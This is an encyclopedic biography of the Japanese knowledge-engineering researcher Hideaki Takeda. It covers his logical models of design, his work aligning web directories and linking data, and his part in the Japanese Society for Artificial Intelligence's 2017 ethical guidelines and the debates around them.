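# Hideaki Takeda: career in knowledge engineering, the National Institute of Informatics and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

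## Training and early research on design, 1986 to 2000

Hideaki Takeda (武田英明) is a Japanese researcher in knowledge engineering and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. NII, established in 2000, does research and runs information services for Japanese universities. Takeda became known for his work on the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data on the web in a form that machines can interpret. He has also served on the board and the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI).

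Knowledge engineering is the branch of AI concerned with writing down what people know in a form that a computer can reason with. An ontology is an explicit, shared specification of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. Abduction is reasoning from something one wants to explain or achieve to a hypothesis that would account for it. A mechanic who hears a rattle and supposes that a bolt is loose is reasoning abductively, and may be wrong because other faults also cause rattles. Takeda came to ontologies and abduction through engineering, and he first researched how designers think.

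### Degrees and first posts

Takeda earned three engineering degrees at the University of Tokyo, a bachelor's in 1986, a master's in 1988 and a doctorate in 1991, according to *Dr Hideaki Takeda*, his member profile at the Research Data Alliance. An earlier profile from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, *Prof. Hideaki Takeda*, gives the field of the doctorate as precision machinery engineering. The university awarded the doctorate on 29 March 1991 for his thesis, *セッケイ カテイ モデル ロン* (roughly, "On Models of the Design Process").

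He then went to the Norwegian Institute of Technology as a postdoctoral fellow, and in 1993 joined the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The Research Data Alliance profile lists him there as a research associate and then an associate professor until 2000, but does not date the promotion. Grant records at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) list him as a research associate in 1993 and 1994 and as an associate professor from 1995, so he was probably promoted in 1995. He moved to NII in 2000.

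The computer science bibliography dblp lists Takeda as *Hideaki Takeda 0001* and has a separate entry for a namesake at Toshiba. The 0001 entry also includes four papers on database hardware from 1989 to 1993 that are probably another person's work. Their co-authors appear on none of his design papers, and for most of that time he was a doctoral student working on something else.

### A model of how designers work

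Takeda's doctoral research was part of work on "intelligent CAD", computer-aided design software that would support a designer's reasoning as well as the drawing. The best-known account of it in English is an article in the December 1990 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 11, No. 4). The issue's contents page lists Takeda, Paul Veerkamp and Hiroyuki Yoshikawa as authors, while dblp also lists Tetsuo Tomiyama. A report version, *Modeling Design Processes*, presents three models of design, each meant to supply what the previous one lacked.

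They first described how the designed object changes. The "metamodel" is the description of the object at any given moment. At each step, the designer picks a scenario, which is a set of design rules and procedures, and applies it to part of the metamodel from one point of view, such as geometry. The new facts this yields become part of the next metamodel unless they contradict the current one or the constraints on the design. If they do, the designer discards them and starts again from the earlier state. The software therefore has to store every past state and the route taken, because otherwise the designer could repeat a failed attempt.

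This left the reasoning inside each step unexplained, as the four authors acknowledged. To study it, they ran what they called design experiments, in which they gave designers a set of specifications, filmed the whole session and sorted the designers' remarks into categories. They found a repeating unit, the design cycle, which has five steps and usually solves one problem. In the third model, they assigned a form of logical inference to every step except one.

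| Step | What the designer does | Reasoning in the logical model |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the problem | Compares the object so far with the specifications and picks out a problem | Circumscription, when a contradiction brings the problem to light |
| Suggestion | Proposes key concepts for solving it | Abduction |
| Development | Builds candidates from those concepts | Deduction |
| Evaluation | Checks candidates by structural calculation, simulation, costing and the like | Deduction |
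| Conclusion | Decides which candidate to adopt | None |

In *Modeling Design Processes*, Takeda and his co-authors gave three reasons for dropping the approach of their earlier work, which treated a design solution as something that follows logically from the specifications and the designer's knowledge. First, specifications are rarely complete at the start, and much of the work in mechanical design consists of refining them. Second, the approach requires rules of the form "for this specification, use that object", which suit routine jobs but are little help with a new product. Third, when the finished object fails the specifications, the fault usually lies in gaps in the knowledge, which deduction alone cannot repair.

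So they turned the formula round:

Ds ∪ Ko ⊢ P

Here Ds is the current design candidate, Ko is knowledge about how objects behave, and P is the set of properties that follow from the two together, including the required specifications (the symbol ⊢ means "logically entails"). Deduction works from left to right, deriving the properties of a given candidate. Abduction works from right to left, looking for a candidate that would have the desired properties. Abduction infers a cause from its consequence, which is a fallacy in strict logic, so its output is only a proposal that deduction then has to test.

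Circumscription, a technique that the computer scientist John McCarthy devised for rules with exceptions, handles contradictions. The authors assumed that a contradiction arises because someone has applied a sound rule in a situation where it does not hold. They attached an "unless abnormal" clause to every rule involved and computed which exceptions would remove the conflict. In their small example, A is true and there are three rules: A implies B, A implies not-C, and not-C implies not-B. Together these yield both B and not-B. One repair is to change the first rule to "A and C imply B". The contradiction goes, but so does the proof of B, and if B was a requirement the designer now has a new problem, which is to secure C. (The second rule still yields not-C, so more revision would have to follow.)

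In addition to this reasoning about the object, the authors described an "action level", on which the designer decides what to do next, such as which problem to take up or whether to put one aside until more information arrives. In the software, procedural rules did this by choosing which knowledge to load and the order in which to run the three kinds of inference.

### A weighing scale, step by step

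The worked example in *Modeling Design Processes* comes from a filmed session on designing a weighing scale. The specifications were that the object is a scale and that a load of 100 kg produces a displacement of 5 mm. The problem at the start is that the design candidate is empty.

The researchers turned the designer's remarks into rules. Under these rules, an object can support a weight if it has a spring. It can measure a weight if it converts the weight into a displacement and has a pinion (a small gear wheel). The displacement is proportional to the weight if the object has a rack (a toothed bar) and the pinion. A weight of 100 kg becomes 5 mm if there is an indicator with many gears.

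In the next step, suggestion, the program works backwards from "scale" through these rules to a list of parts: spring, rack, pinion, and an indicator with many gears. In development, it works forwards from the parts and adds what follows from them, for instance that the object supports 100 kg and that displacement is proportional to weight. The candidate now meets the specifications.

Then the designer remarks that a standard scale must use a simpler mechanism. This remark becomes two rules, that an indicator with many gears is not an easy mechanism and that an object whose indicator is not an easy mechanism is not a scale. The program can now derive both that the object is a scale and that it is not. Circumscription amends the original rule so that an object counts as a scale only if it can measure, can support, and has an indicator that is an easy mechanism. Another round of abduction adds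 "the indicator is an easy mechanism" to the candidate.

The printed session ends there, with the gears still on the list. The designer's rule says that gears are incompatible with an easy mechanism, so the program has turned the remark into a requirement without finding a part that meets it. The program also does not decide whether to adopt the candidate. The authors left this conclusion step out of the logic because they regarded it as a higher kind of reasoning, which weighs everything the other steps have produced.

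The group tested the model by replaying the session in a "design simulator" written in Common Lisp on a Sun workstation. They fed it the rules as the designer's remarks introduced them and found that it could follow the session. They concluded that the model was computable and behaved like the cycle seen in the experiments. Because the same session supplied the rules and served as the test, and people did the translating, the replay is evidence only that the logic can represent a real piece of design work, not that the simulator could design a scale. The group also made a more practical claim, that they could identify missing knowledge or kinds of reasoning by comparing simulated and human sessions.

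In a Japanese paper, *知的CADの開発のための設計過程の分析と論理による形式化*, Takeda, Tomiyama and Yoshikawa (1991) presented the same cycle and its logical form as groundwork for a language for recording design knowledge. Takeda continued working on the subject after he moved to Nara. A February 1994 report from there, *Towards Multi-aspect Design Support Systems*, again treats the logical modelling of design.

### The Universal Abduction Studio

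Takeda, Sasaki and colleagues made the most specific criticism of this approach in *Universal Abduction Studio* (2003). They pointed out that in Takeda's 1994 version of the abduction model, the links between pieces of knowledge had to be in place beforehand, so the system could reach only results that the people who wrote down the knowledge had foreseen. They added that with a fixed stock of knowledge, abduction is equivalent to deduction as a form of inference.

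Their alternative rested on the view that a creative design produces new knowledge, which makes the next design of the same kind easier. This knowledge can be a discovery, but more often it is a combination of known things that nobody had put together in that field. When the group looked back at creative designs, they often found a link between bodies of knowledge with no apparent connection. They thought designers needed computers to help them find such links.

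*Advances in Research into Artifacts (18th Report)* (Sakai, Nomaguchi and colleagues, 2002), which Takeda co-wrote, had already proposed the Studio under that name. It was modelled on a craftsman's workshop. The designer puts a provisional design on a workspace, draws on knowledge bases from different fields, and chooses among reasoning tools that adapt knowledge from one field for use in another. Takeda led a research grant for the project from 2002 to 2004, worth ¥11.1 million according to KAKEN, the database of Japanese research grants. According to the grant summary, the designer chooses the operations and judges the results, and the Studio was not to be an automated design system.

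The group built a first prototype that reasoned only by analogy. It stored knowledge as a graph of concepts and relations. The designer chose a second field to borrow from, and more distant fields gave more surprising but less reliable suggestions. The program looked for identical words in the two graphs, scored the possible matches by how near they were to one another, and treated concepts in matching positions as candidates for analogy. The designer then decided whether a suggested link was meaningful.

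In a small trial, Takeda and colleagues ran their system on two design manuals for a car's wheel cap, one for the shape of an auxiliary rib and one for the position of another rib. The system linked stiffness to prevent cracking, from the first manual, with stiffness for appearance, from the second. They wrote that this link could mean that a designer setting a certain diameter should consider both kinds of stiffness, or simply that the two concepts are similar. In the English abstract they describe the system as discovering a new design idea, which somewhat overstates the result, since in the paper itself they describe the trial as a check on combining knowledge and not as an actual design task.

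Morimoto, Shimomura and colleagues, again including Takeda, reported a prototype in which designer and machine form hypotheses together in *Development of Universal Abduction Studio (10th report)* (2006). In *A Method for Service Concept Development Using Universal Abduction Studio* (2011), Kimita, Kurita and Shimomura applied the Studio to an elevator renewal service to validate it for service design. Takeda was not an author of that paper, but Yoshiki Shimomura had been part of the project since 2002, so these trials all came from people who had helped build the system.

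### Agents, ontologies and robots at Nara

At Nara, Takeda worked on knowledge sharing as well as design. Most of his papers from 1995 to 1999 in dblp have Toyoaki Nishida as a co-author, and many of these deal with sharing knowledge among people, programs and machines. This work fits the later description of ontology in computer science in *Semantic Web and Ontology* (Takeda, 2009) as an extension of knowledge-based systems that arrived in the 1990s and was used mainly for knowledge sharing.

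One project of the mid-1990s concerned cooperation between mobile robots and computer-controlled instruments. Because these machines had different abilities and no common vocabulary, the group gave them three shared ontologies, for objects, space and actions. A request to carry a cup to a table, for example, would use all three to identify the cup, locate the table and determine which actions carrying involves. A mediating program used the ontologies to turn a task into a sequence of actions for the available machines, so nobody had to program the cooperation into each one. The researchers tested the mechanism on task planning for real robots and instruments.

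In *The knowledgeable community* (1998), Nishida, Takeda and three colleagues set out a wider programme for an open system whose members are both people and software agents. It included a way to store raw notes and gradually turn them into formal knowledge, with the incomplete pieces usable in the meantime. It also included a theory for describing the same world from several points of view, which had been a recurring concern in the design research too.

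Takeda also co-wrote papers on Nara's entries in RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, including an inexpensive robot that learned from its camera. In 2000 he published on a robot that recognises everyday objects. The same year, he, Takeshi Matsuzuka and Yuichiro Taniguchi published a paper on finding topics that people have in common by comparing their web browser bookmarks.

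## Semantic Web research and posts at the National Institute of Informatics, from 2000

Takeda has worked at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) since 2000. The dates below come from grant records at NII, his Research Data Alliance profile and a 2007 profile from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST).

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | Associate professor, Intelligent Systems Research Division, NII |
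| 2003–2005 | Professor, Research Center for Testbeds and Prototyping, NII |
| From 2006 | Professor, Principles of Informatics Research Division, NII |
| 2005–2010 | Sumitomo endowed professor, Research into Artifacts, Center for Engineering, University of Tokyo |
| 2006–2010 | Professor, Research Institute for Sustainability Science, Osaka University |
| 2007 | Director, Research and Development Center for Scientific Information Resources, NII (start and end years unknown) |

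He held the Tokyo and Osaka chairs alongside his NII post. In 2005 he chaired the committee that examined Masahiro Hamasaki's doctoral thesis, *Information Sharing among Heterogeneous Information Resources*, at the Graduate University for Advanced Studies (SOKENDAI). Hamasaki became one of his regular co-authors. In 2007 Takeda was also a professor at SOKENDAI.

By December 2025 Takeda was a professor in the Principles of Informatics Research Division and its director (研究主幹). The programme for 日本工学会's *社会受容性のあるAIエージェント実現に向けた倫理* (2025), an engineering societies' symposium on the ethics of AI agents, lists him with both titles. The staff list on the National Institute of Informatics' *Principles of Informatics Research Division* page still gave both in June 2026.

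### Data as triples

The basic unit of data on the Semantic Web is the triple, a statement made of a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose a museum has a record of the artist Hokusai with his name in Roman letters, and a library has one with his name in Japanese.

| Source | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | Print 17 | title | Under the Wave off Kanagawa |
| Museum | Print 17 | artist | Person 52 |
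| Museum | Person 52 | name | Katsushika Hokusai |
| Library | Author 981 | name | 葛飾北斎 |
| Library | Author 981 | born | 1760 |
| Link | Person 52 | same as | Author 981 |

The last line connects the two names, so a program can work out that an artist born in 1760 made Print 17, a fact that neither database contains. In practice the identifiers are web addresses, so two databases cannot use the same number for different people, and a program can look up an address to find out more.

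If the museum and the library publish their triples under an open licence, with links like the one above, the result is linked open data. A knowledge graph is a large set of triples seen as a network, in which each thing is a point and each relation is an arrow between points. People search knowledge graphs with a query language called SPARQL. A query is a pattern with gaps, such as "find every X whose artist is Y, where Y was born in 1760".

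Linking the records is the hard part. If Person 52 were a pupil who had taken a similar name, the link would attach every fact in the library's record to the wrong man. Relations need matching too, because one database may use "artist" where another uses "creator". An ontology that both sides accept settles these terms in advance, but most databases were built separately.

### Matching the categories of two web directories

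Takeda worked on an early form of this problem with Ryutaro Ichise and Shinichi Honiden, also at NII. Web directories such as Yahoo! sorted pages by hand into a tree of categories, but each directory had its own tree and listed pages that the others lacked. The three researchers wanted to add pages from one directory to the right category in another without changing either tree, so that people could keep using the directory they knew.

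Their method compares how the two directories categorize the pages that both list, without using the words on the pages. If most of the shared pages in one category also lie in a certain category of the other directory, the two categories probably correspond. A page that only the first directory lists can then go into the matching category of the second.

They measured the match with the kappa statistic, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. For example, two directories might share 100 pages, of which 20 are in both categories, 5 only in the first, 5 only in the second and 70 in neither. The directories agree on 90 pages, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each category holds 25 of the 100 pages, so by chance both directories would include a page with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and leave it out with probability 0.75 × 0.75. Chance agreement is the sum of the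 two, 0.625.

κ = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.73

Raw agreement would be a poor measure because most pages lie outside any given category. Two categories of 5 pages each with no page in common would still agree on 90 pages out of 100, because those 90 are in neither category. Chance agreement in that case is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The program then tests whether kappa is statistically significant. In the first example, the standard error is 0.10 under the assumption of no real match, so a kappa of 0.73 passes easily. The standard error grows as the number of shared pages falls, so two categories that correspond can fail the test for lack of data.

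*Automated Alignment of Multiple Internet Directories*, by Ichise, Takeda and Honiden, describes how the program searches the trees, starting with the most general category of each directory. When two categories pass the test, the program records a rule linking them, then pairs each with the subcategories of the other and tests again. If a category has no rule, the program can use its parent's.

They tried this on Yahoo! Japan, with about 224,000 pages in 41,000 categories, and LYCOS Japan, with about 48,000 pages in 5,700. The two shared about 25,000 pages, so about half of the pages LYCOS listed were missing from the much larger Yahoo!. They used only the literature sections for the trial. They divided the shared pages into ten parts, learned the rules from nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The system placed more than 80% of the pages appropriately.

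When only the exact category counted as correct, moving pages from Yahoo! to LYCOS worked better than the reverse. Yahoo! had finer categories, and it is easier to move a page from a narrow category to a broad one than to find the right narrow category for it. When the parent category also counted as correct, the difference almost disappeared. In a May 2001 technical report, Ichise, Takeda and Honiden (2001) presented the same method as a general way to align concept hierarchies, including ontologies.

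In *Integrating Multiple Internet Directories by Instance-Based Learning*, Ichise, Takeda and Honiden (2003) moved the test to Yahoo! and Google and compared the kappa method with two others. Naive Bayes, a standard technique, estimates the most probable category for a page from its words. Enhanced Naive Bayes also considers where the first directory filed the page. The kappa method did much better than both, although it used less information than Enhanced Naive Bayes.

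The researchers could test the method only on pages that both directories listed, because they knew the right answer only for those pages. The method is meant for pages that only one directory's editors chose to include, and those may be harder to place.

The group soon began using the words on the pages again. In *Hierarchical Classification of Web Documents Using Combination of Multiple Classifiers* (2004), Ichise, Hamasaki and Takeda used kappa to find a general category and then Naive Bayes to place the page in a more specific one. They called this second stage "pachinko" classification, after the game in which balls drop through rows of pins. On photography pages the combination was much more accurate than kappa alone. On car pages, where Naive Bayes did very badly by itself, the combination scored about the same as kappa alone. In the journal version, *A Rule Learning Mechanism for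 Integration of Concept Hierarchies* (2004), they claimed only that the combination "improves upon or is competitive with" either approach alone.

The need for shared pages remained the main weakness. In *Integrating Internet Directories by Estimating Category Correspondences* (2019), Suzuki and Fukumoto pointed out that the 2003 method depended on many shared links and performed no better than others when there were few. They instead matched categories by running the text of the pages through a neural network, which removes the need for shared pages but brings back the trouble with narrow categories. When they classified pages from DMOZ, a directory on which Google's was based, into Yahoo! categories, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.730 at the top level to 0.221 at the fourth.

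### Communities on the web

From the mid-2000s, Takeda also studied the people who put information on the web. He worked with Yutaka Matsuo and others on extracting social networks from web pages, and they described their system, POLYPHONET, in the *Journal of Web Semantics* in 2007. He also developed StYLiD with Aman Shakya and Vilas Wuwongse, which let ordinary users publish linked data under concepts they defined themselves. Because users define concepts such as "hotel" or "recipe" differently, the three also had to consolidate the definitions afterwards. This was a version of the directory problem, with many small directories instead of two large ones.

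In 2008 Hamasaki, Takeda and Takuichi Nishimura published a network analysis of Hatsune Miku videos on Nico Nico Douga, a Japanese video-sharing site. Hatsune Miku is a singing synthesiser sold with a cartoon character. Amateurs write songs for the voice, and others draw pictures or make animations for songs already online, so a video can have many contributors who never agreed to work together. The three researchers published a follow-up in 2009, "How Can People Create Videos Collaboratively without Collaboration?", with Tom Hope as a fourth author.

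Takeda returned to the subject several times with Rémy Cazabet. According to dblp, they and two colleagues published a method in 2012 for spotting trends in user-made content from how communities in a network change over time. In 2016 the two of them published a paper on Nico Nico Douga as a case of mass artistic cooperation.

### Identifiers and open data in Japan

Linked data about research needs a reliable way to identify researchers, but two people may share a name, and one person may publish under several spellings. ORCID, a non-profit organisation, gives each researcher a permanent number to avoid this confusion. Takeda has been on its board since 2010, according to his Research Data Alliance profile, which dates from August 2015 or later.

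He also worked on the same problem in Japan. In 2009, he and Ikki Ohmukai described how they brought linked data to CiNii, Japan's largest scholarly search engine. In 2014, Kei Kurakawa, Takeda and five colleagues published the Researcher Name Resolver, a system for managing the identifiers of Japanese researchers.

Older records have no identifier, so someone has to work out who wrote what. A 2012 paper that Takeda co-wrote used paper topics and co-authors to match people in KAKEN, the Japanese grants database, with those in dblp. The same clues suggest that the hardware papers in his own dblp entry do not belong there. The mistake may have spread to the CSAuthors bibliography, which counts at least 193 papers under *Hideaki Takeda* from 1989 onwards, the year the hardware papers begin.

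Much of his other linked-data work concerned government. In 2016 he and seven colleagues wrote about building an open data site for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. They called the work a practice for "5-star" open data, the top rating on a scale devised by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. A document under an open licence earns one star, even if it is only a scan. Structured data earns two, and structured data in a format not tied to one company's software earns three. The fourth star requires web identifiers and the fifth requires links to other people's data, and only these last two steps produce linked open data in the full sense.

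This work also involves shared vocabularies. Without them, a program can't add up figures from two agencies that use different names for the same crop. dblp lists Takeda as a co-author of 2018 papers on a core vocabulary of crop names for several government agencies, a common vocabulary framework for open government data called IMI, and the publication of Japan's official statistics as linked open data.

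Another difficulty is that a bare triple has no date. Biologists split and merge species, so a name in an old record may no longer cover the same organisms. Rathachai Chawuthai, Takeda and two colleagues addressed this in a 2016 paper on preserving changes in taxonomic knowledge in linked data. In 2018 Takeda worked with Ruben Taelman and Ruben Verborgh on the theory of querying versioned data.

### Knowledge graphs and language models

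Most facts are in sentences and tables rather than triples. To connect them to a knowledge graph, a program has to decide which thing each name refers to. "Hokusai", for example, may be the artist or a crater on Mercury. Takeda worked on this problem with Ikuya Yamada and Yoshiyasu Takefuji from 2015. In one approach, published with Hiroyuki Shindo in 2016, they learned embeddings for words and named things together. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an item, and items used in similar contexts have similar lists. A passage about woodblock prints is therefore closer to the artist than to the crater. The work led to a public toolkit, Wikipedia2Vec, and in 2020 to LUKE, a language model that represents named things as well as words.

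Tables need different treatment from text because a cell seldom has a sentence around it. Phuc Nguyen, Takeda and colleagues built MTab to match tables to knowledge graphs, and entered it in SemTab, an annual challenge in this task. Given a table with "Hokusai" and "Hiroshige" in one column and "1760" and "1797" in the next, the program has to find the two artists in the graph, recognise the first column as people and identify the relation between the columns as year of birth. Numbers are especially hard to interpret because 1760 could also be a price or a height in metres. Nguyen and Takeda had already worked on labelling columns of numbers in 2018, with a method called EmbNum.

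Once the data is in a graph, people still have to query it, and few know the query language SPARQL. In *SPARQL Generation with Entity Pre-trained GPT for KG Question Answering*, posted in 2024, Diego Bustamante and Takeda used a GPT-type language model to turn ordinary questions into queries. These queries need exact identifiers. A model that correctly identifies Hokusai as the subject of a question may still write Person 53 instead of Person 52, producing a valid query about somebody else. It is therefore reasonable to train the model on the graph's entities beforehand, as the title describes.

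Takeda's 2025 publications listed in the *Hideaki Takeda* entry return to linking. *Full Triple Matcher*, in the November issue of *ACM Transactions on the Web*, is about integrating two differently built knowledge graphs across all the elements of their triples. In the museum example, that would mean recognising that Person 52 is Author 981, that "artist" in one graph is "creator" in another, and that "1760" is the same year as "Hōreki 10" in the old Japanese calendar. The 2003 work matched only categories and could rely on pages that both sides had filed, whereas two knowledge graphs may have no identifiers in common to start from.

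Two shorter papers from the same year use large language models for parts of this work. One uses them to match entities between graphs, where a model's general knowledge could help pair "Katsushika Hokusai" with "葛飾北斎". The other explores extracting knowledge graphs from the abstracts of academic papers. For example, such a program might produce the triple "κ-statistic method, improves on, Naive Bayes" from the abstract of the 2003 directory paper.

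## Roles in the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and its work on ethics

JSAI is the learned society of AI researchers in Japan. Takeda has served on its board, but the years are unknown. He was on its ethics committee by June 2016 and was still taking part in the committee's public events in January 2020.

It is unclear whether Takeda ever chaired the committee. On 6 August 2018 JSAI announced that a greeting from a new chair was on the committee's website, but the notice does not name the chair. Takeda moderated the committee's session at the 2019 annual conference and spoke for the society at a symposium in January 2020. Reports of these events do not describe him as chair, though a chair might well do both. JSAI's board also has a director for ethics, who works with the committee. A Hokkaido University researcher won election to that post in June 2021, according to the university's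 *JSAI Board of Directors* (2021).

### The journal cover and the draft code

In January 2014 the cover of the society's journal showed a robot drawn as a young woman, holding a broom and with a cable running from its back. Many people criticised the picture as sexist. The society set up its ethics committee the same year.

Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the committee when it wrote its code, gave a more general reason for its creation. He said the society formed it under its then president, Hitoshi Matsubara, because public attention to AI had been growing. His account is in JSAI's detailed report of a public discussion, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」* (2017). The same report includes a comment from a member of the public who had heard that the committee began with the cover dispute and wanted it to clarify its position on freedom of expression. The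 two explanations are compatible, since the dispute was an example of that public attention.

By June 2016 the committee had nine members, including a science fiction writer and a science journalist. Takeda had already worked with at least two of the other members, with Toyoaki Nishida at Nara and with Matsuo on social networks.

The members first tried to define AI ethics, but they could not agree even on what counted as AI. They decided to start with a narrower task, a code of conduct for researchers. In their slides for the 2016 conference, they also said they feared that, during an AI boom, someone outside the field might publish "three principles of AI" without much thought. They did not want the subject to become a political or marketing tool, and believed that researchers needed a public voice of their own to prevent it.

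JSAI published the draft code on 7 June 2016. The committee revised it that December after comments from the conference, the public, ethics specialists and the journal's editors. According to Matsuo, the board rejected the text once before approving it as the Ethical Guidelines in February 2017.

In a statement of 28 February 2017, Matsuo (2017) said that the committee wanted a basis for talking with the public. He quoted Shun Tutiya, a panellist from the year before, who had said that people needed to know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". The committee had no immediate plan to check papers or research projects against the code, but would consider a practical process if most members and most of the public wanted one.

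### The nine articles

The first eight articles apply to JSAI members and the ninth applies to AI. The last column below shows how strong the wording of each article is in the society's Japanese text.

| Article | Subject | What it asks | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contribution to humanity | Serve peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect human rights and respect cultural diversity | Plain statement, "strive" |
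| 2 | Law | Respect laws, intellectual property and contracts, and do not use AI with intent to harm others | "Must" |
| 3 | Privacy | Handle personal information properly | "Duty" |
| 4 | Fairness | Recognise that AI can create inequality, and avoid discrimination when developing it | "Take care", "strive" |
| 5 | Safety | Keep AI safe and controllable, and inform and warn its users | "Take care", "strive" |
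| 6 | Integrity | Make no false or vague claims, and explain the technology's limits | Plain statement |
| 7 | Responsibility to society | Examine the results of one's own AI, warn of dangers, prevent misuse and protect whistleblowers | "Must", "strive" |
| 8 | Dialogue and self-improvement | Help the public understand AI, and learn from the public | "Strive" |
| 9 | Compliance by AI | Be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI members do | "Must" |

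Under Article 9, AI must be able to follow the guidelines on the same terms as a JSAI member before it can become a member of society, or something equivalent. The article does not give any AI that status or guarantee it to a system able to comply. It also does not apply to the systems people use now, because nobody is proposing them for membership. Their makers are responsible for them under the first eight articles.

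Matsuo compared the article to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, because the article extends the rules to what researchers make. It is also recursive, so if an AI that meets the condition builds another AI, the second must meet it as well. He said the committee included the article to make people ask what it means to be a member of society, and whether a machine could follow an ethical code.

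Article 9 drew most of the criticism at the public discussion on 24 May 2017, part of the society's annual conference in Aichi. The guest was Danit Gal of the IEEE, an international engineering association that was drafting its own guidance on AI ethics. She praised the Japanese code for asking researchers to learn from the public as well as inform it. But she saw a possible double standard in Article 9, which expects machines to be as responsible as people although no machine can yet bear responsibility. She argued that if AI was to become a member of society, the code should address AI's rights and obligations, but it did not.

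The committee members defended the article on different grounds. Matsuo pointed to Japanese culture, in which the cartoon robot Astro Boy and the belief in myriad gods make it easy to imagine living alongside machines. Nishida said that AI would soon make decisions about driving and financial trading, and that existing law and customs had developed to govern humans, so it could help to give AI some standing like a company's. Koichi Hori said that the committee took no position on whether AI was equal to humans, which was for society as a whole to decide.

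### The missing mention of sexism

Scholars have criticised the final code for not mentioning sexism, although the cover dispute had prompted the code. They are right about the text, which mentions neither sexism nor gender. Article 4 comes closest, since a member who built a hiring program that marks women down would plainly violate it. But the dispute was about how researchers imagine their machines and whom they imagine doing the housework. Article 4 is about developing and using AI, so a member could follow it fully and still approve the same cover for the society's journal.

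The society later held a symposium on diversity and inclusion in the AI research community, and published a report of it on 26 February 2021. This answers part of the criticism, because who belongs to a research community affects what its members find normal, and a more mixed group might have stopped the cover before it was printed. But the symposium came seven years after the dispute and four years after the code, and it did not change members' duties under the code.

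### Takeda at the 2017 discussion

Takeda was one of ten panellists at the May 2017 discussion and spoke twice, according to the detailed Japanese report. JSAI's English summary lists him on the panel but attributes no remarks to him, and JSAI's longer English report leaves out the panel session.

Takeda first spoke in answer to an audience question about whether the guidelines would restrict research. Matsuo had already replied that they would not, because JSAI was a free place. Takeda said the board's discussions had changed "should" in the 2016 draft to "strive to", and that the main difference was that the guidelines would not be an obligation. He asked people to see them as a constraint in a positive sense, not as regulation.

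He was right about the status of the guidelines. Under the preamble, members need only bear them in mind when they act, and the society had no plans to enforce them. But the softening was incomplete, since Articles 2, 3 and 7 still contain "must" or "duty". The first two mostly restate existing law, but Article 7 goes further by requiring members to warn the public about potential dangers of AI they have developed. Nishida, who spoke next, was also reluctant to call the code entirely free of constraint. He distinguished institutional constraints from those in a researcher's own mind, and thought a guideline with neither would not be quite right.

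Takeda's second remark was about whether engineers should build something just because they can. Satoshi Kurihara had said that engineers could not promise to leave a feasible technology unbuilt, and Hiromitsu Hattori had added that most of them believe their work improves society. Takeda said that he too would build what was technically possible and regarded what he made as neutral or beneficial. But he called Kurihara's argument "probably an excuse", because nobody knows whether a thing will make life better, and engineers build it hoping that it will.

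He then suggested that a real constraint might require researchers who create a new technology to list its likely effects on society, including negative ones, and have somebody assess those risks. He said the next generation of AI research might need this. Researchers are already meant to examine their own results under Article 7, so the new element was assessment by someone else. He did not say who would do it, or whether a bad assessment should stop the work.

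Assessment of this kind is routine for medicines. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, Japan's medicines regulator, listed Takeda as a member of its AI subcommittee in April 2017. It is not known whether this influenced his suggestion.

The English summary includes Takeda's idea in a stronger form and without his name. Takeda had said only that something like a system for assessing possible misuse might become necessary, but in the summary "other panelists" say such systems "would be required". The same sentence includes a call for researchers to imagine a technology's effects as fully as they can, which is closer to what Hori said after Takeda.

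### Freedom and fairness, 2019 and 2020

JSAI's *【開催報告】2019年度人工知能学会全国大会企画セッション「AI研究に自由はあるか？」* (2019) describes a conference session on whether AI research is free, which Takeda moderated on 4 June 2019. By then governments, companies and international bodies had issued principles for AI, and the session was about how researchers should respond. Takeda asked the panelists how their fields should balance changing social institutions with changing the technology to solve ethical problems.

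Several answers suggested that the two are hard to separate. A researcher from Omron warned that as AI reduces uncertainty, insurance could begin to exclude vulnerable people, and that institutions would need to respond. Insurance pools people who cannot tell in advance which of them will fall ill, and good predictions break up the pool. Arisa Ema, a member of the ethics committee, said that companies were trying to make AI fair when organisations and society were structurally unfair.

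Hiroshi Nakagawa of the RIKEN research institute used the trolley problem as an example, in which a vehicle cannot avoid hitting someone and has to "choose" whom. He said that in Japan, lawyers and ethicists tend to raise the problem and engineers then try to build an AI that can solve it. In Germany, he had come across the view that engineers should design a traffic system in which the problem never arises.

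Takeda closed the session by announcing a new prize from the committee, the AI ELSI Award (ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues). He said it would be open to social activities as well as research papers. The society published the results of the award's third round on 29 May 2026.

On 9 December 2019, the society's ethics committee and machine learning groups from two other Japanese societies issued a statement on machine learning and fairness. Its two main points were that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions and that the researchers were working on machine learning that could contribute to fairness. They followed it with a symposium in Tokyo on 9 January 2020, which drew more than 300 people, many of them from companies. Takeda spoke for JSAI at the opening, where he stressed the importance of clearing up misunderstandings about machine learning and introduced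 the 2017 guidelines. The symposium report does not list the statement's signatories, so it is unclear whether he signed it personally.

The statement's first point works better as advice than as a description. A program assists a bank's staff if they read its credit score and then decide for themselves, but if the bank rejects every applicant below a certain score, the program has in effect made the decision, whatever the researchers intended. The idea of AI as a mere tool is also far from Article 9, which describes AI as a member of society, though the statement was about existing technology and the article about a possible future one. Nishida had warned in 2017 that calling even current AI a tool was risky, because in the long run it would become more like a partner.

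### Later statements

JSAI issued a message on large generative models on 25 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and a proposal for its fortieth anniversary on 13 June 2026. The committee's website lists both by title and date, with no signatories. Neither document is evidence of Takeda's own views, and there is no record that he spoke for the society about them or held office in it at the time.

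### Law and the relation between humans and AI

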